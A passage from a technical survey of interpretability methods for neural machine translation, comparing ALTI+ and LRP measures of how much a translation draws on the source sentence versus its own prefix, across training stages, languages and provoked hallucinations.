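In the first decoder layer that would be the end of the calculation. From the second layer up, the vectors at the prefix positions contain source information that the layers below have added, so part of what comes from "around" is really German. Write A^l for the matrix of shares that decoder layer l gives to the encoder's vectors, and B^l for the shares that it gives to the prefix positions. The source contributions R then build up from layer to layer:

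R^1 = A^1 × C_enc

R^l = B^l × R^(l−1) + A^l × C_enc

The term with B^l represents source information that entered in lower layers and passes through the prefix positions. The term with A^l represents what layer l takes directly from the encoder. After the last layer, R^L contains a contribution score for every source token at every translation step.

The contributions of the prefix tokens are simpler, because prefix information enters only at the bottom of the decoder:

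P = B^L × … × B^2 × B^1

If the second layer in the example has the same shares as the first, and all three vectors that enter it are 60% source, the source contribution becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the prefix contribution becomes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

### Dependence on the number of layers

In that example, a second layer raised the source contribution from 0.6 to 0.84, although both layers divided their input in the same way. The effect is general and follows from the recursion by a short derivation that is not in Ferrando and colleagues' paper.

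Suppose that in decoder layer l the residual connection around cross-attention has the same share, ρ_l, at every target position. Let S_l be the total source contribution after that layer. The layer takes 1 − ρ_l directly from the encoder. The remaining ρ_l comes from vectors in which the source already has a share of S_(l−1). Therefore

S_l = (1 − ρ_l) + ρ_l × S_(l−1)

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

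1 − S_l = ρ_l × (1 − S_(l−1))

Below the first layer there is no source information in the decoder, so S_0 = 0. For a decoder with L layers, it follows that

S_L = 1 − ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_L

With a residual share of 0.85 in every layer, the source contribution is 1 − 0.85^6 = 0.62 in a six-layer decoder and 1 − 0.85^12 = 0.86 in a twelve-layer decoder. The source contribution in the twelve-layer decoder would also be 0.62 if the residual share were 0.92 in every layer.

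The higher value may reflect a real difference, since a decoder that attends to the source twelve times may well end up with more source information than one that attends to it six times. But a deeper model may also change its vectors less in each layer, which would alter the shares per layer too. This can happen, as the twelve-layer M2M encoder kept more of each token in place than the six-layer encoder did. The formula alone therefore can't correct for depth, and a raw value of 0.62 in one model doesn't mean the same as 0.62 in another.

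A threshold for flagging translations with a low source contribution may not work for models of different depths. If the residual share rose from 0.85 to 0.95 in every layer during a hallucination, the source contribution would fall from 0.62 to 0.26 in the six-layer model and from 0.86 to 0.46 in the twelve-layer model. A threshold of 0.4 would catch the hallucination only in the six-layer model. Comparisons within a single model avoid this problem, and Ferrando and colleagues used M2M for all the language pairs they compared.

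LRP depends on depth in the same way. In the earlier example of a three-layer decoder, the layers passed 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of the total relevance to the encoder, from top to bottom. The top layer kept 0.7 of the total, the middle layer kept 0.5 out of the 0.7 it received, and the bottom layer kept 0.4 out of the 0.5 it received. The product of these fractions is 0.4, the prefix's final share.

### Agreement with human word alignments

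Ferrando and colleagues compared the shares in cross-attention with word alignments for 508 sentence pairs, in which human annotators had linked each word to its translation. They trained the six-layer German–English model on proceedings of the European Parliament, using five random seeds. The alignment error rate measures how far a method's links differ from the human ones, so lower is better. They used the fifth decoder layer because earlier work had found that the second-to-last layer tends to learn alignments best.

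| Measure | Alignment error rate (mean and standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 ± 1.7 |
| Vector lengths | 41.4 ± 1.4 |
| Vector lengths, with normalisation and residual | 42.5 ± 0.8 |
| ALTI+ shares | 38.8 ± 1.3 |

ALTI+'s advantage of 2.6 points over plain vector lengths is about twice the spread between seeds, so it is probably not due to random variation in training. In the third row, adding normalisation and the residual connection to the length measure didn't lower the error, which suggests that the advantage comes from using distance.

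This check provides little evidence about the balance between source and prefix, because an alignment depends only on the relative sizes of the German words' contributions. If the residual's share were 0.8 instead of 0.2, and the German words divided the rest in the same proportions, the alignments would be identical. The test also uses a single layer, so it doesn't check the multiplication across layers. Ferrando and colleagues point out that an explanation can match human alignments without being faithful to the model, or be faithful without matching them. The test in which they provoked hallucinations and saw the source contribution fall is more direct evidence about the balance.

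ALTI+ no longer has the lowest error on this test either. In the 2023 paper, Ferrando and colleagues listed an error of 36.4 for a gradient-based method from 2019 and 26.0 for their own new measure, which calculates how much each encoder vector raises the score of the target word. On M2M, the new measure had an error of 27.3, against 36.4 for the distance measure and 96.4 for attention weights. Part of this improvement arises because the new measure is calculated for a specified target word, while the distance measure is not. This matters because the annotators aligned the words of a human translation, and the model might have preferred other words at those points.

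### Attention to the EOS token as a way to skip the source

The German–English model often put most of its cross-attention on the source's EOS token, but ALTI+ assigned that token almost no contribution because the vector the token supplies is close to zero.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that full attention to "dich" adds (2, 1) to a residual of (1, 1). The output is (3, 2), and the residual's share is 0.4. Now suppose that 90% of the attention moves to an EOS token whose vector is (0, 0). Cross-attention then adds only (0.2, 0.1), so the output is (1.2, 1.1). The residual's share rises to 0.87, which means the layer has passed on the prefix information almost unchanged.

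Ferrando and colleagues concluded that the model uses closing tokens to skip the source because attention to the EOS token correlated with the residual's share, most strongly in the last decoder layers. Clark and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2019 that attention to special tokens in BERT might work as an instruction to do nothing.

The correlation confirms the mechanism but is weaker evidence about its purpose. Even if the heavy attention to the EOS token were only a by-product of training, more attention to a vector close to zero would almost automatically shrink the cross-attention term and raise the residual's share. Better evidence for a purpose is that the heavy attention occurs at particles and word endings that depend mostly on the prefix. Blocking attention to the EOS token would provide stronger evidence, because it would show whether the model then translates such words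 worse, but Ferrando and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

Using LRP on an English–French model, Voita and colleagues instead found that the source EOS token contributed much more to the translation than the other source tokens did. Different languages and training data may explain some of the disagreement with ALTI+, but the difference in methods could also contribute. LRP passes part of the relevance back through the attention weights, so a token that receives attention can be assigned relevance even if its vector adds nothing, whereas ALTI+ counts only what the vector adds. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by running both methods on the same translation model.

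### What ALTI+ leaves out

ALTI+ ignores the feed-forward network in each layer. A reasonable argument for this is that the network processes each position separately, so it can't move information from one token to another. In the ALTI paper, Ferrando and colleagues also tried adding the network's layer normalisation and found that the effect was negligible in ten BERT models.

ALTI+ does not account for the feed-forward network, which can change the proportions within a vector. If the vector at "around" is half German and half English, the network could amplify the German half and suppress the English one, and ALTI+ would still treat the vector as half and half. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) argues that the parts of a layer outside attention can considerably affect how information mixes. It proposes an alternative, Value Zeroing, which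 sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how the output of the whole layer changes. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) attributes Value Zeroing's greater reliability mainly to the fact that it covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward network and residual connections.

ALTI+ also stops before the model turns its last vector into probabilities, which Ferrando and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose that after "Look around" the model gives "you" a slightly higher score than "yourself". ALTI+ produces one set of shares for the vector behind both scores, so it can't show which German word, or which part of the prefix, made "you" score higher than "yourself".

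Ferrando and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with ALTI-Logit, which uses the fact that a word's logit is the sum of the amounts each layer adds to it. In their example, the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". If the token "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Doing the same for a rival word and subtracting shows which tokens led the model to favor one word over the other.

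ALTI-Logit doesn't give a source contribution between 0 and 1, and its amounts can be negative. It includes what the feed-forward networks add to the logit but doesn't trace these amounts back to input tokens, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out. The 2023 paper deals mostly with decoder-only language models. Its translation experiments used the logit amounts to align words and didn't compare the source with the prefix.

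### ALTI+ and LRP compared

The most important difference between the methods is that LRP explains a logit, while ALTI+ explains a vector. In the block from the table, the source vectors were (2, 1) and (−1, 0), and the residual was (1, 1). If the logit of the predicted word depends only on the first component, LRP with α = 1, β = 0 assigns relevance in proportion to the positive amounts, 2 and 1, so the source gets 0.67 and the prefix 0.33. If the logit depends only on the second component, the amounts are 1 and 1, and each side gets 0.5. ALTI+ gives the source 0.6 and the prefix 0.4 in both cases.

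A vector may contain much source information that doesn't affect the next word. For example, the decoder might carry information about a German verb that it will need only at the end of the sentence. ALTI+ counts this information towards the source contribution and LRP largely doesn't, at least in principle. LRP is therefore more relevant for explaining why the model chose a particular word, while ALTI+ is closer to a measure of how much of the source is present at that point.

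The methods also treat the first word of a translation differently. Voita and colleagues assign the source a contribution of exactly 1 there, while ALTI+ counts the start symbol as a prefix token like any other. With a residual share of 0.85 in each of six layers, the start symbol would contribute 0.38 to the first word. ALTI+ averages over a translation therefore don't include the automatic 1 that makes short translations seem to use the source more under LRP.

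A high prefix contribution in ALTI+ doesn't always mean that the model relies on its earlier words, since some of it may belong to the start symbol. Heatmaps for Llama 3, a language model, in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* show that ALTI-Logit gave high importance to the beginning-of-text symbol. Because ALTI+ calculates a separate contribution for every token, a researcher can check how much of the prefix contribution belongs to the start symbol and leave it out.

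ALTI+ divides by the total in every block so that the shares add up to 1. LRP's conservation principle is supposed to make this rescaling unnecessary, but *A Close Look* reports that the 2021 version of LRP doesn't conserve relevance within attention blocks and restores the total afterwards by normalising. If that is right, both methods get their shares partly by rescaling, and conservation is not evidence that either method's balance between source and prefix is correct.

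ALTI+ probably needs less computation than LRP for whole translations. LRP needs 22 backward passes for a translation of 23 tokens, while ALTI+ gets the vectors and attention weights for every position from one forward pass over the finished translation, because it doesn't depend on the predicted word. Calculating the shares still takes some computation, because each pair of positions needs its own transformed vector. With 20 source tokens, 23 target tokens and six layers on each side, there are about 7,000 vectors, and the number grows quickly with sentence length. Ferrando and colleagues give no timings. For a single prediction the advantage would be small, and *A Close Look* rates the two methods' computation as similar, with two forward passes for ALTI-Logit and one forward and one backward pass for LRP.

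ALTI+ also depends on the network's design, because the formulas above assume that the network normalises after adding the residual. Many newer models normalise before attention instead, and Ferrando and colleagues had to derive the decomposition again for them. *A Close Look* adapts ALTI-Logit to Llama but not to BERT, which normalises after adding the residual, because that would have required a substantial redesign.

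It is still unclear whether one approach is more accurate. *A Close Look* tested ALTI-Logit and two versions of LRP on English sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject, and measured how high each method ranked the subject. A score of 1 means that the subject always came first. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81, the version of LRP with fixed attention weights 0.71, and AttnLRP 0.63. On a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion parameters, the scores were 0.62, 0.53 and 0.81, in the same order. The paper does not explain why ALTI-Logit scored higher than AttnLRP on the first model and lower on the second. Both models have only a decoder, and the test measures how the methods rank words within one text.

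There is still no such comparison for translation models. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, fed the contribution maps of one translation model into the attention of a smaller one and measured how much the smaller model's translations improved. Maps from attention weights, Value Zeroing and one gradient-based method helped most. The paper describes ALTI+ and LRP as related work but reports no results for either.

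## Source contribution in ordinary translation

A low source contribution is a warning sign only if it is lower than usual, so we first need to know the usual level. Most of the evidence comes from Voita and colleagues (preprint 2020, conference paper 2021). They trained a standard six-layer Transformer on one million English–French sentence pairs from WMT14, a public data set from a 2014 translation competition, and used LRP to measure the contributions of the source sentence and the model's earlier output.

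Each result is an average over the sentence pairs mentioned earlier, which all have 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens. If the lengths had varied, an average for the twentieth position would have mixed the middles of long translations with the ends of short ones. Sentences of 16, 25 and 29 tokens showed the same patterns.

Voita explains in *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* that the team was interested mainly in how contributions change and less in their absolute values. That is a sensible way to read the results, because a different choice of α and β could shift all the values.

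### Changes over the course of a translation

The source contribution falls as the translation grows. Voita and colleagues expected this because a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source tokens to translate next and contains more words that the next word has to fit. A French adjective, for example, must match the gender of a noun that may stand several words earlier.

Another, simpler reason could be that a longer prefix has more tokens to receive relevance. If every input token received the same amount, the source contribution would be 20/21, or 0.95, at the second target token and 20/42, or 0.48, at the last. The real effect of length is probably smaller. Self-attention takes a weighted average over the prefix, so doubling the number of prefix tokens doesn't double the vector that the block adds. The paper doesn't separate this effect from the other two.

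The source contribution drops sharply at the last target token, EOS. This makes sense because anyone who sees "Look around you." with its full stop can predict that the sentence is over without reading the German. A low source contribution can therefore be normal at the end of a sentence, even if it would look alarming in the middle.

The drop also affects averages over whole translations, because it partly offsets the first token's automatic source contribution of 1. If the EOS token has a source contribution of 0.3 and the tokens between the first token and EOS have 0.6, the average is 0.62 for a translation of 5 tokens and 0.60 for one of 25. Without the drop, the averages would be 0.68 and 0.62.

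### How concentrated the contributions are

The source contribution is a total, so it can't show whether one source token supplied most of it or all of them supplied a little. To measure this, Voita and colleagues divided each source token's contribution by the source total. This gives shares p_1 to p_S that add up to 1, and their entropy is

H = −(p_1 × log p_1 + … + p_S × log p_S)

Low entropy means a few tokens dominate. With 20 source tokens and logarithms to base 2, H is 4.3 if all contribute equally. If one token has a share of 0.81 and the other 19 have 0.01 each, H is 1.5. The source contribution could be 0.6 in either case.

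In the English–French model, the entropy over source tokens rises until about two thirds of the translation is complete and then falls, but it is very high for the final punctuation mark and the EOS token. Voita and colleagues conclude that ending a sentence requires broader context. The source contributes relatively little to the EOS token, and that contribution is spread across the whole sentence. The decoder may be using the source at that point to check that nothing remains untranslated, though the entropy alone can't confirm this.

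The entropy over prefix tokens is higher for longer prefixes, which Voita and colleagues interpret as non-trivial use of longer contexts. Some of this increase is expected, because entropy can't exceed 1 with two prefix tokens but can reach 4.5 with 22. Still, if the model used only the last two tokens, the entropy would never exceed 1, however long the prefix. So the increase is decent evidence that more distant tokens contribute too.

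### The source tokens that contribute most

Voita and colleagues also added up what each source position contributes to the whole translation. For a source of S tokens and a translation of T tokens, the total for position k is

(S/T) × the sum over all steps t of R_t(x_k) / R_t(source)

The source contribution is highest at the early steps, so dividing by R_t(source) keeps them from counting more than the late ones. The factor S/T makes the average over all positions equal to 1.

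The source's final punctuation mark and last content token, like its EOS token, had higher total contributions under LRP than the other source tokens. Voita and colleagues suggest that these tokens help at many steps, perhaps by indicating how far away the end of the sentence is or what tone it has. For instance, a question mark can affect how a French sentence begins.

Apart from these three, earlier source tokens contributed more than later ones. Voita and colleagues tentatively attributed this to English and French having roughly the same word order, and left language pairs with very different word orders, such as English and Japanese, to future work. Their explanation seems incomplete, because if each source word contributed only when its own translation was due, all the words would have similar totals. Early words have higher totals only if they continue to contribute afterwards, as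 a subject might when the decoder reaches a verb that has to agree with it.

### Prefixes written by people and by the model

The prefixes so far came from reference translations, which are human translations used for evaluation. When Voita and colleagues instead gave the model prefixes from its own translations, the source contribution was higher and the entropy over source tokens was lower.

They think this may be because the model's translations are simpler. Earlier studies found that machine translations have fewer rare words and simpler syntax than human ones, and stay closer to the word order of the source. A human translator may start with what came last in the original. To continue such a translation, the decoder has to work out from the prefix what is still missing and how to fit it into the new structure. After a literal prefix, the next word often corresponds to the next word of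 the source. Voita similarly suggests that simpler prefixes require less reasoning on the target side.

This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary simplicity separately from authorship. A more direct test would compare literal and free human translations of the same sentences. The two sets of prefixes may also have come from different source sentences, since all the translations in a set had to be equally long and a model's translation often differs in length from a human one.

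Exposure bias does harm through mistakes in the prefix, and the model's ordinary translations presumably contain few serious ones. This would explain why exposure bias did not produce the opposite result, even though the model had trained only on human prefixes.

The normal range used to detect hallucinations should therefore come from the model's own translations. A range based on reference prefixes would be too low, so some translations with an unusually low source contribution would fall within it.

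### More training data

Voita and colleagues also trained models on 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 million English–French sentence pairs. Models trained on more data generally had a higher source contribution, and their contributions were concentrated on fewer source tokens at every step. Both patterns held whether the prefix came from the reference translation or from the model itself.

The models also differed in how long they trained. Each trained until it stopped improving, which took about 57,000 batches with 1 million pairs, 220,000 with 2.5 million and 600,000 with 5 to 30 million. The model trained on 1 million pairs also used batches half the size, so it processed about 0.9 billion source tokens, compared with about 19 billion for each model trained on 5 million or more. Longer training probably explains little of the difference between the 1-million-pair model and the others, because that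 model's contributions hardly changed in the second half of its training. It can't explain any differences among the models trained on 5 to 30 million pairs, since they all trained for the same number of batches.

One possible reason for the trend is that even a small corpus contains many examples of common French word sequences, while a rare English word may appear with its translation only a few times in a million sentences. More data would then improve the model's use of the source more than its use of the prefix. The paper doesn't test this, although work on the stages of training offers some support for it.

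### Stages of training

Voita and colleagues found that, in the model trained on one million pairs, the source contribution first fell during training, then rose, and then changed very little. Most of the change happened in the first stage. After about 20,000 of the 57,000 batches, contributions were already divided among all the tokens almost as they were in the finished model. In a model trained on 20 million pairs, a further slow stage followed, in which the contributions became more concentrated again.

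Early target positions changed the most. At the end of the first stage, they also had the highest accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the model gave the correct token the highest probability. Only the longer training sentences have a twentieth token, so the model gets more training on early positions.

A fall in source contribution followed by a rise suggests that the model first learns to write the target language and only then to connect it to the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) tested this idea in a follow-up, *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, by looking at what models write during each stage. They used English–German and English–Russian data, where the source contribution also fell and then rose.

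The three parts of the title refer to older statistical systems, which had separate components for fluency, word translation and word order. Voita and colleagues tracked one property of the output for each component. They scored fluency with simple language models, which rate a text by how common its short word sequences are. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. They also measured how far the word order departed from the source's.

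| Stage | Source contribution | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls | Frequent words, then frequent phrases, with little connection to the source |
| 2 | Rises | Rapid improvement, close to word-by-word translation |
| 3 | Changes little | Increasingly complex word order, with almost no change in BLEU |

For the first 500 training steps, the English–Russian model produced only the ten most common tokens. As training progressed, an English–German model translating "six months of construction works, that's brutal" first repeated the most frequent token, then produced frequent pairs and triples of tokens, then longer stock phrases, and only then words related to the source sentence.

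This supports LRP as a measure of the balance. Output that consists of the same few words regardless of the source can't be drawing much on the source, and the source contribution falls during the period when the model produces such output. The match is approximate because, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge, the boundaries between stages are less clear in the translations than in the contributions.

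The source contribution is higher near the beginning of training than at the end of the first stage, even though an untrained network can't translate anything. LRP divides relevance between the inputs whether or not the network has learned to do anything useful with them, so a high source contribution doesn't guarantee that the model is using the source correctly.

In the third stage, the translations improve in a way that the source contribution doesn't reflect. Between steps 40,000 and 80,000, the English–Russian model's BLEU score rose by only 0.4, but the word order of its translations kept moving away from the English. One of its earlier translations left out "configuration" from the phrase "axis configuration". The phrase can't keep its English word order in Russian, and Voita and colleagues attribute the omission to a failure to reorder it.

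Voita and colleagues also found a practical use for the difference between translations from early and late in training. Some models produce all the words of a translation at once, and they are usually trained on the output of an ordinary model because it is simpler than human text. When the ordinary model's training was stopped after 40,000 steps instead of 200,000, the model trained on its output scored 1.1 BLEU higher. The early translations were almost as good as the later ones but had simpler word order.

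*Assessing the Bilingual Knowledge Learned by Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) reports a similar order in how models learn phrases. Models learned short phrases faster than long ones, and phrases that keep the source's word order faster than those that change it. Over the course of training, the correlation between BLEU and the learning of short phrases was 0.992. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will be highly correlated.

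The translations of a recurrent network and of a decoder-only Transformer, which processes the source and its translation as one sequence, went through the same stages. The comparison covers only the translations, so it doesn't show that the source contributions in these models would change in the same way.

### Translation into Zulu and Xhosa

Ferrando and colleagues (2022) used ALTI+ to compare language pairs within a 418-million-parameter version of M2M, the twelve-layer multilingual model. They paired English with French, Spanish, Zulu and Xhosa, using sentences from FLORES-101, a multilingual test set. French and Spanish each have more than 100 million sentence pairs available for training, while Zulu and Xhosa have fewer than one million.

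The source contribution was much lower when translating from English into Zulu or Xhosa than from those languages into English. The results for French and Spanish were similar to each other. Since all the results come from one model, its depth can't explain the difference.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in Zulu or Xhosa may affect the model much as a disturbed prefix does, because the model was trained on so little text in these languages. The model would then ignore the source, as in a hallucination. An English prefix would be familiar enough to prevent this. They report no test of this idea and call for further research.

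Zulu and Xhosa also differ from English in ways unrelated to the amount of data. They form long words from many parts, which a tokeniser is likely to split into several pieces. Even in a good translation, the last piece of a word depends heavily on the output before it, so a language whose words are split into more pieces could have a lower average source contribution. Measuring only the first piece of each word would help to separate the two explanations, as would translating into Finnish, which also has long words but far more training data. If the hypothesis is right, the Zulu and Xhosa translations with the lowest source contributions should also be the ones most often unrelated to the English.

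M2M also shows that contributions don't always represent content. The model uses language tags, special tokens that mark the language of a text. A tag adds to the total for whichever side it is on, although it contains nothing about the meaning of the sentence. In a Spanish–English example, the tags contributed almost the same amount to every output token except proper nouns such as "Mr. Williams" and English words used in other languages, such as "hobby", to which they contributed less. Ferrando and colleagues saw this across the data set, and think that the model doesn't need the tag for words that occur in several languages.

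### Models trained without paired translations

Tourni and Wijaya (2023) applied LRP to unsupervised translation, in which a model learns from separate texts in each language without seeing human translations. The model learns mainly through back-translation, in which it translates a real sentence into the other language and then learns to recover the original from that translation. It also learns to restore damaged sentences in each language. They compared this method with ordinary training on sentence pairs and with a mixture of the two, for English paired with French, Gujarati and Kazakh.

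In the French and Kazakh models, the source contribution again dropped at the very start of training, so at least this part of the pattern doesn't depend on paired data.

Other results were less consistent. Back-translation raised the source contribution in the French and Kazakh models, but in the Gujarati models it was lowest when back-translation was the only method. Tourni and Wijaya also report, contrary to Voita and colleagues, that models with less data had a higher source contribution. They attribute this to the lack of substantial supervision but don't explain why less supervision would increase use of the source.

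Part of the explanation may be that Voita and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while Tourni and Wijaya began with networks that had already learned to fill in missing words. A decoder that already has some knowledge of the target language may go through a different first stage of training. Tourni and Wijaya's smallest set of paired data was also much smaller, at about 22,000 pairs. Learning to restore damaged sentences could also raise the source contribution, since most of the correct output is already in the input. None of these explanations has been tested directly, and Tourni and Wijaya's account of entropy is too inconsistent to settle the matter.

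The English–French results show that a higher source contribution doesn't necessarily mean a better translation. The unsupervised model had a higher source contribution than the model trained only on 23 million pairs, but its BLEU score was 21.8, compared with 41.8. Its translations stayed closer to the source word order, so more literal translation might explain part of the difference in source contribution.

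The Gujarati results are weak evidence about translation in either direction. No Gujarati model scored above 2.65 BLEU. In the published examples of translation from Gujarati into English, the fully trained models copied most of the Gujarati sentence, which requires the source but no knowledge of what it means.

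## Hallucinations provoked by disturbing the prefix or the source

Hallucinations are rare in clean text, so the researchers who first measured source contribution during hallucinations had to provoke them. They expected the source contribution to be low. Xu and colleagues later named this expectation the low-source-contribution hypothesis, which holds that a model hallucinates when it relies too much on its own earlier output and too little on the source. Two experiments seem to confirm the hypothesis and another seems to contradict it, but the experiments disturbed the model in different ways.

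### Unrelated words in the prefix

Voita and colleagues shuffled the French sentences in their evaluation set, so that their English–French model received each English sentence with the beginning of some other sentence's translation as its prefix. They then used LRP to measure the source contribution at every position.

The source contributed much less at every position than it did with reference prefixes, even when the prefix was a single token. The entropy over source tokens was also high and roughly constant, so the remaining source contribution was spread across many tokens.

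The drop after one token is surprising, because a French sentence that begins with "Nous" could still translate many English sentences. Voita and colleagues concluded that the model tends to fall into a "hallucination mode" even after a very short random prefix. They contrasted this with a 2019 study by He and colleagues, in which a language model recovered from an artificially distorted beginning. But recovery is easier for a language model, because its continuation only has to be sensible and doesn't have to match a source.

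The experiment shows that an unrelated prefix outweighs the source by more than a related prefix does. It doesn't really test recovery, because the model never continued the text itself. At the tenth position, all nine earlier tokens came from the unrelated sentence, regardless of which tokens the model had given the highest probability. Voita and colleagues don't report those high-probability tokens, and some of them may have been reasonable translations of the English. They inferred that the model was in a hallucination mode from the low source contribution, so the result can't also be independent evidence that the source contribution is low when a model hallucinates.

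### An unknown token in the prefix

Ferrando and colleagues induced hallucinations in their German–English model by inserting an unknown token, the symbol for anything outside the model's vocabulary, into the prefix and having the model continue the translation. They identified the hallucinations with a procedure that Lee and colleagues proposed in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They counted a case as a hallucination if the translation scored at least 20 BLEU without the unknown token and at most 3 BLEU with it.

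ALTI+ measured a lower source contribution in the disturbed translations than in the undisturbed ones. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that the model makes little use of the source when it hallucinates.

This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the random prefixes, because the BLEU scores identify the hallucinations without using the source contribution. The procedure is still rough, because a translation can share almost no word sequences with the reference, and so get a very low BLEU score, without being detached from the source. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this about their own version of the test in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*. When they applied it to ChatGPT, the cases it found included output in the wrong language and a statement that an English sentence couldn't be translated into Vietnamese.

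The results are also harder to interpret because Ferrando and colleagues trained the model on parliamentary proceedings and tested it on transcribed talks, so the text was already somewhat unfamiliar before they disturbed anything. The unknown token also stays in the prefix for the rest of the translation, so part of the higher prefix contribution may come from that token rather than from the words the model wrote. ALTI+ could separate the two contributions, but the paper reports only the total for the source.

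### Misspellings, capitals and extra tokens in the source

Xu and colleagues left the prefix alone and disturbed the source. They trained an English–Chinese Transformer on 18 million sentence pairs and took 50,000 of the pairs as starting material. They then changed the English sentences in one of three ways:

- deleting characters at random, with a probability of 0.1, to create misspellings
- capitalising the first letter of words at random, also with a probability of 0.1
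- inserting a token at the beginning, which could be frequent, rare, in between or a punctuation mark

A case counted as a hallucination if the translation of the original sentence scored above 30 BLEU against the reference, the translation of the disturbed sentence scored below 3 BLEU against the original translation, and the output was not a copy of the English. These criteria left 623 pairs of good and hallucinated translations from misspelling, 270 from capitalisation and 1,307 from insertion.

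In one case, the English sentence said that Republicans Abroad would not hold a similar election or send delegates to the convention. When a few letters were dropped ("Repulicans", "runing"), the Chinese output said that administrators have the right to keep or delete any content in the comments they oversee.

Xu and colleagues used LRP with the same settings as Voita and colleagues. The source contribution was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations than in the translations of the undisturbed sentences. They called this only slightly higher, although 0.1 is not negligible for a share that runs from 0 to 1. They concluded that the hypothesis of a low source contribution does not hold for hallucinations a model produces itself. The published graph covers only the first 15 tokens of each translation and combines all three kinds of disturbance, so it doesn't show whether misspellings and inserted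 tokens had the same effect.

They also checked the older idea that a hallucinating model concentrates on the source's EOS token. That token supplied 10.8% of the source contribution in the hallucinations and 11.2% in the good translations. Both figures are far above the 3% or so that each of the 30 source tokens would supply if the contribution were divided evenly. In the hallucinations, the contributions of the other tokens became more concentrated, especially on the start of the source, and varied less from step to step.

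The source can contribute this much to a translation unrelated to it because its influence doesn't have to be correct. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* offers one possible explanation. It proposes that disturbances are most likely to cause hallucinations in sentences that the model has memorised, and supports this by comparing the most memorised training sentences with random ones. It measures memorisation by comparing how well models translate a sentence when they have and haven't seen it in training. Xu and colleagues took their sentences from the training data, so some of them were probably memorised. If the model recognises a sentence as a whole, a few missing letters might lead it to a different memorised text. The output would then be wrong even though the source still determined it. Nobody has checked whether this happened in Xu and colleagues' data.

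Partial copying could also explain the extra 0.1, because copying depends heavily on the source. The filter removed an output only if it scored 50 BLEU or more against the disturbed English sentence, so outputs that copied a smaller part of the English could remain. Separating these outputs from the fluent, unrelated Chinese ones would show whether they account for the increase.

Other work confirms that small changes to the source can ruin a translation, although it doesn't measure the balance between source and prefix. Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, inserted an unknown token into 200 Romanian sentences that their model had translated well into English. The translations became much worse, especially when the token came early in the sentence. Inserting the common Romanian token "e" did less harm. An Estonian–English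 model was far more robust to the same treatment.

Large models trained on many languages also seem fairly robust. Guerreiro and colleagues tested the M2M models with Xu and colleagues' disturbances on translation from English into 31 languages. The average hallucination rate was at most 0.3% for languages with little training data and zero for those with the most.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the disagreement.

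| | Input disturbed | Who wrote the translation | Method | Source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Prefix | Forced text throughout | LRP | Much lower |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Prefix | The model, after one forced token | ALTI+ | Lower |
| Xu and colleagues | Source | The model | LRP | About 0.1 higher |

Xu and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Voita and colleagues' because a model's real output is unlike a prefix that researchers force on it. If ALTI+ and LRP broadly agree, that can't be the whole explanation, because the German–English model generated almost all of its own text and the source contribution still fell. The choice of method can't fully explain the difference either, because two of the experiments used LRP with the same settings and got opposite results.

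Of the three differences, only the choice of which input to disturb matches the results by itself. This choice might matter because the decoder has to condition on an unknown token or unrelated word in the prefix at every later step, while a disturbed source still provides plenty of material, some of it misleading.

But more than one of these explanations could be right. Forced text might have lowered the source contribution in one experiment, and something about ALTI+ might have lowered it in another. If LRP credited source tokens in the hallucinations Xu and colleagues studied merely for the attention they received, as it may do with the EOS token, ALTI+ might have shown a drop in the same cases where LRP showed a rise. The experiments also used different languages and training data. No two of them differ in only one respect, so although they can rule out some simple explanations, they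 can't establish which one is right.

Researchers could apply both methods to the same hallucinations to separate the effect of the method from everything else. They could also take a hallucination provoked by a misspelled source and feed it to the model as a prefix, together with the correctly spelled source. The output text would stay the same, so any difference in source contribution would have to come from the misspelling.

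Hallucinations also occur in simultaneous translation without a disturbed prefix or a misspelled source. *On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines models that begin translating before the source sentence is complete. A wait-k model reads k source words, then alternates between writing one word and reading another. A translated word counted as hallucinated if an alignment tool couldn't match it to a source word that the model had read. On German–English talks, this applied to 31.3% of words with k = 1 and 11.5% when the model could read the whole sentence first.

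They measured each input word's influence by disconnecting one word at a time and recording how much the probability of the next word changed. They then divided the largest change caused by a prefix word by the largest change caused by a source word. If these changes were 0.3 and 0.2, the ratio would be 1.5. Hallucinated words tended to have high ratios, while the ratios of other words were most often near 1.

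So a model can rely heavily on the prefix and produce words the source doesn't support even when it writes the whole prefix itself. The source was incomplete in this case, which suggests that a defective source doesn't always keep a high contribution. Whether source information is missing or misleading may matter more, because the model can draw on a misspelled word but not on one it hasn't read.

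However, the definition of hallucination weakens this evidence. Articles and particles often have no counterpart in the source and depend on the prefix even in a perfect translation, and the 11.5% figure for whole sentences presumably includes many of them. Zhong and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the comparison with human alignments for 100 Chinese–English sentences, but better alignments don't solve this problem. Zhong and colleagues also didn't study fully detached translations.

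### Exposure bias and the persistence of a hallucination

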